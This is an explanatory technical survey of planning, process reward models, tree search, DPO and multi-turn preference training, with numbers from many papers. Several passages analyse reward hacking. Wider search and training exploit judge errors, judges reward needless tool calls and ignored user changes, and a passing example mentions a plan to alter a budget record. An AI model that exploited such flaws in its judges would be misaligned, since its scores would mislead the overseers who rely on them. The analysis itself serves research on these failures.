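In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured when search helps by switching off parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

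| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| none, only one step of look-ahead | 46.7% |
| to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| both of these, but no search after training | 90.3% |
| both of these and search after training | 100% |

The policy therefore kept most of the benefit of planning after the search stopped. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. Search after training was crucial only in Go and in the control of a swinging robot arm.

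Raising the search budget to 625 simulations after training lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points compared with the usual budget. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model built up along the longer paths.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which examines every move instead of favouring those the policy proposes. Performance collapsed even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model, so the value estimates must have caused the failure. They were probably least accurate after moves that the policy rarely made. The policy steers MuZero's usual search toward familiar moves, which gives some of the same protection as staying close to a reference policy.

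### The effective horizon

Some tasks need little look-ahead. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 tasks from standard benchmarks in which actions have predictable results: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of generated video games and 33 grid worlds. For each task, they computed the Q-values of a random policy, which are the average returns after each action if every later action is random.

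In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest of these Q-values was optimal, even though the Q-values include no knowledge of how to play well later. This strategy was optimal in 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO, a common training algorithm, solved within 5 million steps, and in 24 of the 60 that PPO failed to solve.

Greedy choice on these scores fails when one wrong move can ruin a good plan. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or enter a path that gives 10 if its next three moves are all correct, with four options at each. Random play completes the path one time in 64, so entering it is worth only 0.16 on average, and the greedy agent takes the safe reward. An agent that first checks every sequence of three actions will find the one that enters the path and makes two correct moves. From there, random play succeeds one time in four, for an average reward of 2.5,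 so this agent takes the path.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty. Their planner tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions available at each step, one decision requires Aᵏ · m continuations. The effective horizon H expresses this number as a power of A:

H = k + log_A m

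The formula uses the k that gives the smallest H while still letting the search find the best action reliably. With four actions, k = 1 and m = 16, each decision requires 64 continuations, so H is 3. If the task lasts 50 steps, an exhaustive search would have to try about 10³⁰ complete action sequences. In most of the tasks, the effective horizon was much shorter than the task itself, and it predicted PPO's learning speed better than earlier measures did.

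A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added randomness by making the games sometimes repeat the previous action. In more than half of these versions, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Many of the others needed only two to five steps of look-ahead.

These results show that greedy choice can work well when its scores come from exact rewards. They are weaker evidence about harder tasks, since the benchmarks ran for at most 200 steps, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require sophisticated reasoning. A human overseer also has to estimate an action's later effects without being able to run thousands of continuations.

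### Process reward models

There is no rule for judging a language model's partial solution to a mathematics problem, so developers train a process reward model to score each step. An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer.

A process reward is often a learned judgment, despite its name. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) treat the score as an estimate of the chance that some continuation of the partial solution is correct. If the score ranked every possible step correctly, search would add nothing. Search can help when the score is imperfect because it lets the system evaluate later steps before committing to an early one, and solutions are usually easier to judge when they are nearly complete.

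Several kinds of search can use these scores. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and again keeps the best. Greedy best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search can complete each candidate solution and pass the final score back up the tree. By 2024, Snell and others were treating this extra computation at answer time as a new way to improve language models.

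Cinquin and colleagues compared these methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the process reward model released with it. The model answered 72.7% correctly with best-of-8, 71.9% with beam search and 71.2% with Monte Carlo tree search. The differences among these three were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. Accuracy with greedy best-first search was 46.0%, partly because it completed fewer solutions.

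At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems. A perfect judge would have reached that figure without tree search by picking out the correct answer. A majority vote among the eight, with no judge, reached 71.4%, so this judge added little.

The scores were also less reliable early in a solution, where tree search depends on them most. Their correlation with whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was even lower on types of problems outside the reward model's training data. The study covers only one pair of models, but the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) also reports that search works more efficiently with a perfect checker than with a learned process reward model.

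### Why a wider search can do worse

Consider a hard step at which only one possible continuation in ten can still lead to the right answer. The system samples some continuations and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the judge normally scores good continuations above dead ends, but gives a small share of dead ends a falsely high score that beats everything else. The chance of keeping a good continuation is then:

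| Continuations sampled | Perfect judge | 0.5% of dead ends overrated | 5% of dead ends overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% | 30% |
| 16 | 81% | 76% | 40% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 75% | 5% |

With four samples, the three judges are almost equally useful. With 64, the perfect judge nearly always succeeds and the worst one does worse than picking at random. As with best-of-n, extra samples include options the judge overrates as well as good ones. Search therefore makes an accurate judge more useful and an inaccurate one more harmful.

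In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) proved a version of this for process rewards with normally distributed errors. They also showed how the risk grows with depth. If a search keeps one partial solution and has a 2% chance of choosing a dead end at each step, its chance of still being on a good path is 82% after 10 steps but only 36% after 50. Keeping several partial solutions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the search then fails only when all of them are dead ends.

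Ordinary beam search gave mixed results in their experiments. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH-500 problems, beam search guided by a process reward model scored 72.4% at a budget of 16 solutions, while best-of-16 scored 75.2%. At a budget of 64, the two were almost level, at 76.6% and 76.8%. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, beam search scored 91.4% on easier school problems, while best-of-64 scored 89.6%.

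Joo and Klabjan's remedy keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another. Similar solutions are likely to share a scoring error, so a varied set is less likely to consist entirely of overrated ones. On MATH-500, this method beat ordinary guided beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model and budget. Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the scores in a test on 100 problems. At one noise level, accuracy fell by 12.7% of its original value for the ordinary search and by 1.4% for the varied one.

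Developers also train language models on the results of guided search, the method MuZero uses for games. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies this to a model that looks up documents to answer questions. Its process reward model penalizes flawed steps, so that training doesn't reinforce a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. The search also compares each finished answer with a known correct one, which limits how much errors in the step scores can affect it. Where no correct answer is available, training would teach the policy the reward model's errors, and it would repeat them even when acting without search.

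### How well current judges score agent runs

An agent that uses software over many steps is harder to judge than a mathematical solution, because its task often has no single correct answer. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,171 pairs of agent runs. The two runs in each pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge must pick the better one. A panel of AI models supplied the correct choices. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs, and their agreement ranged from substantial to almost perfect.

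The best of 21 judges, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% across the test's categories, where guessing would give 50%. No judge reached 70% on the hardest planning tasks with several turns of conversation, and GPT-5 scored 46% on them. GPT-5 was the best judge of whether an agent had refused a harmful request properly, at 85%, although that category had only 51 pairs. When the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than guessing.

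Wang and colleagues deliberately included bad runs that looked plausible, so these figures don't measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary runs. Newer models have also outperformed those in the test. But some of the errors followed a pattern, which makes them easier for a search to exploit than random mistakes. Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly. They gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and missed cases in which an agent kept to its original plan after the user had changed the request. Selecting the highest-scored of many runs would favour such behaviour, as would training a policy on the selected runs.

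Long runs are also hard to judge one step at a time. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the individual steps of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points on single steps and by 11 to 22 points on locating the first error. Tree search depends most on its judge's ability to locate the first error, because it has to abandon a bad branch at the point where the run went wrong.

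## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies that people have compared, without the separate learned score that best-of-n sampling and tree search apply to a model's outputs. The training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. DPO involves no search or reinforcement learning, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same objective that reward-based training maximizes.

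### From a penalized reward to a loss on comparisons

For one prompt with possible replies y, that objective, the expected score with a KL penalty, is

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The policy that maximizes it is the reference policy tilted toward high scores:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for the score shows why no other policy does better:

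r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this expression into the objective gives β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every reply the model could write. Developers therefore usually approach π* by reinforcement learning. DPO avoids Z by using only comparisons. The two replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

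r(w) − r(l) = β ln(π*(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π*(l)/π_ref(l))

Here w is the preferred reply and l is the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry rule turns this gap into the probability that a rater prefers w. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

loss = −ln logistic(β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

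The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is the model's implicit reward. Anyone with both models can compute it for any reply.

### One comparison in numbers

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies and β is 1. The table shows how the scores tilt the reference policy, with Z equal to 3.78:

| Reply | Reference probability | Score | Reference × e^score | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1.36 | 36% |
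| B | 30% | 2 | 2.22 | 59% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 5% |

Raters compare only A and B. B's score is 1 higher, so about 73% of them prefer it. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the formula predicts an even split. The loss when a rater chooses B is then 0.69. Under the tilted policy, B's implicit reward is 0.67 and A's is −0.33. The gap of 1 gives the correct 73%, and the loss for the same choice falls to 0.31. With a smaller β, the policy must move much further from the reference policy to produce the same gap. At β = 0.1, the same scores would give B a probability of 99.99% under the tilted policy.

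Each training update raises B's log probability and lowers A's. The size of the update depends on the probability the formula still gives the wrong choice, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 at the tilted policy. Pairs the model already ranks correctly therefore have less influence. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Many datasets contain only one verdict per pair. If that verdict is for B, the loss keeps falling toward zero as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, instead of reaching a minimum at 73%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that a variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) counters this by setting a fixed target for the gap and penalizing any distance from it.

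In the first experiments with DPO, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning with PPO. It also matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

### Between the two designs

DPO training involves no planning. The model generates no new replies during training, so it can't find one that a reward model overrates and learn to repeat it. But the target policy is the one that perfect optimization of a learned reward would produce. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent implicit reward, with the same predicted choices and the same best policy. If raters tend to prefer long answers, that bias enters the implicit reward as it would enter a separate one, and it directly affects the model's behaviour.

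DPO also makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. The reward and the policy are the same network, so developers can't inspect the learned reward before they train the policy.

This derivation treats the whole reply as one action, so planning and greedy choice differ only within the reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early token limits what can follow.

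### Logits as Q-values

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated the derivation with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The best policy under the KL penalty then has the form

π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

where Q is the expected total of later reward and KL penalties if the model writes token a next, and V is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model already works this way. It gives each possible next token a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by the same exponential rule. The logits, multiplied by β, therefore act as Q-values. Taking the most probable token is greedy choice on these values, and ordinary sampling is a softer version of it.

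On this reading, DPO fits a learned judgment. The implicit reward of a single token, β ln(π/π_ref), equals the token's reward plus the change in V it causes, which is an optimal advantage. Training only on verdicts about complete replies can therefore teach a model which parts of a reply matter. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, in which they changed an offer of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The token scores changed most at these two errors and hardly moved elsewhere. The example was hand-picked, and they presented it as an early sign that needs larger tests.

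Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every language model's logits are optimal Q-values for some reward function. This is true even of a model that nobody has trained on preferences, so the proof alone doesn't show that a model's judgment is good. How closely the reward matches what people want depends on the comparisons used to train the model.

The same paper tested what search adds to these scores. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable reply. Suppose one first token has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely endings, while another has a probability of 40% and leads to only one. Greedy decoding takes the first token and produces a reply with a probability of 6%, although a reply with a probability of 40% was available. Beam search keeps several partial replies, so it can find the more probable one. Rafailov and colleagues proved that searching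 for the most probable text under an ideal DPO policy is the same as planning over its implicit reward with the KL penalty included.

A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized 256 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with the ones people had preferred. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer text. The network and its scores stayed the same, so the decline came from the wider search, as it did when steps in mathematical solutions were overrated.

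### Learning the advantage as a policy

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) takes the same idea to tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model, in which raters compare the summed advantages of two clips. They also assume an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a number α setting the size of the bonus. For such an agent, the optimal advantage has a simple form:

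A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s)

The log probability of an action can therefore replace its advantage. CPL scores a clip by summing α ln π(a | s) over its steps, discounted by γ, and trains the policy so that preferred clips score higher than rejected ones. CPL needs no reward network, value estimate or planner. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same state.

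This also removes a problem with separately learned advantages, whose highest value in a state can drift away from zero and mislead a planner. In CPL, the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so when the number of actions is finite, no log probability is above zero and a loop's total score can't be positive. Hejna and colleagues proved that the learned scores are always the exact optimal advantages for some reward function, although with limited data that function may not be the rater's.

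The experiments tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of agents that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward from the same comparisons and then trained a policy to maximize long-run return. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the policy received the robot's exact state, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policy worked from camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks. Training on images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL, which needed more than four times as many parameters.

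A trained expert agent had labelled these clips by estimated regret, so the labels fit CPL's assumption about how raters choose. Results were mixed with 100 or 500 real human comparisons of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL scored 109.1 against P-IQL's 88.6 on one hopping dataset, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the regret model fits the walking dataset poorly, because a single person had labelled it using rules set in advance.

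### Overoptimization without a separate reward

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but too much training still makes its outputs worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured this with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

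For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference policy. The models with the loosest limits on KL divergence did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

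In the example with three replies, raters compared only A and B, so the loss depends on how much the policy has raised B relative to A and not on C. The tilted policy gives the three replies 36%, 59% and 5%. A policy that gives them 1.9%, 3.1% and 95% predicts the same 73% preference for B and has the same loss, although it nearly always writes C, the worst reply. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 1.35 nats, compared with 0.21 for the tilted policy, but the DPO loss doesn't include this divergence. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, the KL limit holds at the ideal solution but doesn't constrain the policy during training.

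A real network starts from the reference policy and won't jump to such an extreme, but it can drift that way. When the 2024 study trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task, all three methods made both compared sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. CPL has the same weakness. Hejna and colleagues reduce it by giving rejected clips less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay with recorded actions.

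Developers had already noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred replies as well as rejected ones. Part of this drop is unavoidable. If a policy changes the chances of two replies from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the log probability of the first rises by 0.59 and that of the second falls by 1.61, so the average change under the reference policy is negative. Developers usually train the reference policy to imitate the preferred replies, which makes those replies similar to its typical samples, so their average log probability has to fall. In the summarization tests, win rates improved at first during this fall and declined only later. A falling probability therefore means that other replies are becoming more likely, but doesn't by itself show that training has failed.

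DPO's errors arise differently from a planner's. In the travel example, suppose no comparison includes a plan to alter the budget record. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO has no step that would find this plan and single it out, but it also has no step that would detect the plan becoming more likely. DPO does make some systematic errors, such as exaggerating simple features of the preferred replies, especially length. Smaller models do this more than larger ones. In the 2024 study, correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization.

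Accuracy on held-out comparisons gives little warning that a model's win rate is falling. For DPO and SLiC, the two measures had almost no correlation. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) also found that, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, a DPO model's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as the model moved away from its reference policy, while its win rate peaked and then fell.

In the same study, a run with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning showed no such fall, and its learned score and win rate rose together. This doesn't contradict the 2022 overoptimization curves, because the researchers tested only a limited range of training and a decline could begin beyond it. DPO had a higher win rate than the reinforcement learning run at equally small KL divergences, before DPO's decline began.

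### When the two methods share a target

By the derivation, DPO and reward-based training have the same ideal policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition: the ideal policy must itself favour the replies that people prefer. For every pair in the data, this requires

ln(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) > −(r(w) − r(l))/β

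Suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write the worse reply as the better one, the better reply scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The tilt multiplies the better reply's relative probability by e², or about 7.4, so the ideal policy still favours the worse reply by about 13.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy favours the better reply by about 220 to 1.

Yang and colleagues proved that when the condition fails, DPO can reduce its loss while the policy continues to prefer the rejected reply. The loss measures improvement over the reference policy, and odds of 13.5 to 1 in favor of the rejected reply are a large improvement on 100 to 1. The updates also weaken as the policy improves, from a weight of 0.5 at the start to what would be 0.09 by the time the two replies became equally likely.

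They conclude that the two methods then optimize different objectives, since the result of reward-based training is the best compromise between score and KL penalty. However, a DPO model that fitted the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly would reach the same ratio of 13.5 to 1. The result is therefore better evidence that a poor reference policy can spoil the target both methods share than that reward-based training would escape the problem. It also gives developers a reason to check which reply the model favours, as well as whether the loss is falling.

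The methods can also differ because no network can represent every reward or every policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy can't represent the right answer. If the reward model and the policy have the same kind of limitation, an online version of DPO, which gathers comparisons of the current policy's own replies, can outperform both methods. Limited data can favour a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues constructed a case where the true reward is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few features, and showed that reward-based training needed far fewer comparisons than DPO.

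### Implicit and explicit rewards

A DPO model can also rank new replies by their implicit reward. An explicit reward model starts from the same language model but computes a score from the network's internal representation of the complete reply. Even when developers train both on the same data with the same loss, the explicit model usually ranks unfamiliar replies more accurately.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of this gap to the implicit models' sensitivity to wording. They wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, meaning they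 nearly always preferred the paraphrased disagreement.

The reason is that tokens compete for probability. If training makes a model more likely to begin its reply with "Yes", other openings must become less likely, including "Absolutely", which means the same thing. Explicit scores don't compete in this way. If the network represents "Yes" and "Absolutely" similarly, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

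The pattern held for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat data, the implicit reward models did worse than the explicit ones on ordinary test replies and on replies that the researchers had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. But when the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better.

Some researchers had proposed another explanation, that an implicit model must learn to write good replies as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but couldn't produce any. A system can therefore learn to judge answers well without being able to produce the ones it rates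 highly.

### Fixed comparisons and fresh samples

Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Online methods sample new replies from the current policy during training and then judge them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DPO needs less memory but can perform worse when the model's own replies differ from those in the dataset, while reward-based training lets the reward model generalize to those new replies.

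Raheja and Pochhi report a theoretical result that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the replies that any policy might write, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best policy would write. This may explain why PPO tends to do better than DPO when the comparisons lack variety. The procedure in the original DPO paper partly avoids the problem because it draws both replies in each pair from the reference policy, but a developer who uses a public dataset may be training on replies from quite different models.

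Iterative DPO is a common compromise. Developers first train a preference model on the existing comparisons. The current policy then generates several replies to each new prompt, the preference model scores them, and ordinary DPO trains the policy on the best and worst reply to each prompt. After a few rounds, this often works better than one pass of offline DPO. Unlike offline DPO, it uses a separate learned score and a form of best-of-n selection.

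Having a model label more replies helps even though both methods start from the same human verdicts and the extra labels can't add information about what people want. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of the gain to the explicit preference model. They used a larger reward model as the ground truth, as Gao and colleagues had done, and trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one at picking the best and worst of a set of new replies, at every set size tested from 2 to 16.

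One likely reason is that the implicit model is too flexible. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the implicit model could memorize them all, while the explicit model did no better than chance because it had no pattern to learn.

They also proposed an offline method, DP3O, in which the explicit model estimates how likely people are to prefer each reply in the existing pairs. DPO then trains on these probabilities as well as on the original verdicts. The table gives the average win rate of the 2.8-billion-parameter model against the starting model's replies and the preferred replies in the data. The columns differ in how many training labels the researchers reversed:

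| Method | No labels reversed | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |

With clean labels, iterative DPO improved with every round and finished well ahead of offline DPO, though training took 2.67 hours instead of 0.92. With 45% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO was worse than offline DPO from the first round and kept declining. The preference model had learned little from such noisy data, but the policy was still trained on its choices of best and worst as if they were correct. Rating fresh samples gives a policy feedback on its own behaviour, which helps if the preference model is accurate but otherwise trains the policy on that model's errors.

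This helps explain why some studies favour DPO and others favour a separate reward. DPO compares well when the policy stays close to its reference policy, as in the low-KL results of *Ultra-DPO*, or when the only available judge is poor. A separate reward does better when the policy moves further from the reference and the judge remains reliable on the policy's new replies.

DP3O avoids the repeated selection and took 1.55 hours. It came second to iterative DPO on clean labels but did best at both noise levels. Replacing its explicit preference model with an implicit one made the results worse, which supports the researchers' view that the kind of preference model matters as well as the fresh samples.

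## Training on the next reply or on the whole conversation

Iterative DPO gives a model feedback on its own replies, but the task still ends after each one. In a real conversation, the user's response depends on what the model has just written. Dialogue therefore lets researchers directly compare training a language model on the score of its next reply with training it on results several turns later.

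*Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes static tasks from interactive ones. In a static task, the conversation so far comes from a fixed dataset and the model's reply has no effect on later turns, whereas in an interactive task the reply changes what the user says next. Ordinary preference training is static because it samples and scores replies to the last message of a recorded conversation, without continuing the conversation.

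### Why models answer when they should ask

This set-up discourages clarifying questions, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Users usually want a direct answer, but a question may serve them better when the model lacks the information to answer well. A rater can hardly tell whether the question helps without seeing how the user responds and what the model does next.

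*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. An ordinary model wrote the code at once and added steps the user hadn't requested, such as removing common words. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. A model trained to look ahead first asked what the user wanted, and its final code passed every test. A judge that rated only the first replies for helpfulness preferred the immediate answer, but the question scored clearly higher when the score included later turns.

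Scoring one reply at a time amounts to a discount factor of 0. This does no harm if the score already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, but models' behaviour suggests that the score often leaves that effect out. On a test that mixes clear and ambiguous questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous ones, and Llama-3.1-8B on 16%. After Wu and colleagues trained the Llama model on coding conversations, it asked on 53%. It also asked more often when the question was clear, answering 72% of those directly instead of 90%, but this increase was about half as large.

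### Comparing finished conversations

Shani and colleagues train on comparisons between two finished conversations. In their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), the current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the chance that a rater would prefer one to the other. A value network then predicts this verdict from earlier points in the conversation, which shows how much each reply helped. The Q-value of a reply y is

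Q(s, y) = expected [chance of beating the policy's own conversations − α · KL penalties from this turn on]

and each update changes the policy to

π_new(y | s) ∝ π_ref(y | s)^(αη) · π(y | s)^(1−αη) · e^(ηQ(s, y))

The first factor pulls the policy back toward the reference policy with strength α, and the last favours replies that tend to lead to winning conversations. The size of the update is η. Shani and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to a policy that no other policy beats once the KL penalties are included. The procedure doesn't need the Bradley–Terry rule, which can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

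AI models took every human role in the main experiment. Gemini wrote lessons in which a teacher didn't know how the student preferred to learn. The researchers trained small T5 models to play the two parts, then improved the teacher model using Gemini's comparisons of whole lessons.

The researchers also trained baseline teachers on judgments of single replies, in two ways. In the first, the judge compared two replies by how each would affect the whole lesson, which is a far-sighted judgment without planning. In the second, the researchers continued the lesson from each reply and had the judge compare the endings. According to a separate T5 judge, lessons from the better version of MTPO beat those from the two baselines 65% and 63% of the time. Lessons from reinforcement learning on an ordinary reward fitted to whole lessons beat them 60% and 59% of the time. With Gemini as judge, this reinforcement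 learning method beat the first baseline in 82% of comparisons for a teacher with 3 billion parameters, but in only 55% for one with 770 million.

Shani and colleagues suggest that the effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to judge, and that estimates based on continued lessons go out of date as the policy changes. This is evidence that planning can achieve more than greedy training on far-sighted judgments. It is weak evidence about safety, because the training labels and the measure of success both came from Gemini's preferences, so a teacher that exploited a flaw in those preferences would have scored well.

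### Finishing the same conversation twice

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduced a method called REFUEL that needs no value network. It works in five steps:

1. The current model talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. At that turn, it writes two alternative replies.
3. It continues the conversation to the end from each of them.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
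5. Training adjusts the model's probabilities for the two replies to match the difference between the scores.

The last step uses the same cancellation as DPO, since both replies follow the same history, and training fits

(1/η) · [ln(π_new(y)/π(y)) − ln(π_new(y′)/π(y′))] ≈ r(conversation with y) − r(conversation with y′)

If the conversation that began with a question scores 0.5 higher than the one that began with a direct answer, and η is 1, the training target multiplies the odds of asking the question rather than answering directly by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The score difference between a single pair of conversations is noisy, but on average it equals the difference in Q-values.

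Gao, Zhan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated user. GPT-4 compared the results with the original model's conversations on 500 test prompts. The baselines in the table use REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends. They differ in who wrote the earlier turns and in which replies training could improve:

| Earlier turns | What training improves | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average over five turns |
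|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the dataset | last reply only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| the model's own | last reply only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| from the dataset | any reply, for the final score | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| the model's own (REFUEL) | any reply, for the final score | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Far-sighted training and practice on the model's own conversations each added about 2.5 points on average. The gain from practice comes from less compounding error, not from planning, as when an imitator learns from situations it has reached itself. Both gains are modest relative to the standard error, which is about 2 points at any one turn. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B averaged 61.2%, though REFUEL's model was ahead of it on the last two turns.

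In a second test, the user's questions came from a dataset and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, against 73.4% for the best baseline. The baseline with the highest learned score won 70.4%, so a higher score again did not mean better conversations.

### Looking a few turns ahead

CollabLLM scores each candidate reply by sampling how the conversation might continue. GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few turns, and the system then computes

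score = task success − cost of length + a judge's rating of engagement

The average score over several simulated continuations estimates the reply's Q-value. Developers can then train on these scores with DPO or reinforcement learning. The planning happens in the simulation, so the score for a single reply already includes the reply's later effects. The score has the same form as a learned judgment, but the prediction of those effects comes from a model of the user instead of from an overseer.

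Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. In simulated mathematics conversations, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5% with online DPO. The share of code that passed its tests rose from 11% to 13%, and the score for similarity to the target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8. Engagement ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 on the document task, but the training reward included a similar rating. When the researchers varied the reward on the document task, rewards based on the next one to three turns worked better than any of the three immediate rewards they tested.

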